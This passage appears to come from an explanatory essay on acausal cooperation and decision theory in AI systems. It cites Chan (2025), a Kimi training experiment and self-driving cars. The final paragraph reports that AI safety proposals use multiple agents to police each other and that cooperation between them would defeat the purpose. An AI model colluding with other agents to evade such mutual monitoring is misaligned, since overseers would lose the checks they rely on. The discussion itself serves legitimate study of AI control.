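Cooperation between different models is harder than cooperation between copies, because a copy can treat its own reasoning as evidence of what the other will do. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studies cases in which agents influence each other without communicating or taking any other causal action. According to a comment on related work, different models may need advanced abilities to predict one another as well as a willingness to cooperate.

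The early researchers expected AI systems to face Newcomblike problems because people can copy software. The Kimi experiment shows that such a problem can arise during training, but its designers created it deliberately. The self-driving cars are better evidence that such problems arise unplanned, though the cars face people who respond to a known policy rather than copies that reason alike.

MacDermott and colleagues note that several AI safety proposals use multiple agents to police each other, and that cooperation between those agents would defeat the purpose. The shift towards CDT that training produced in Kimi could be useful in such proposals. But a developer who wanted copies to work together on a shared task might have to train against that shift.
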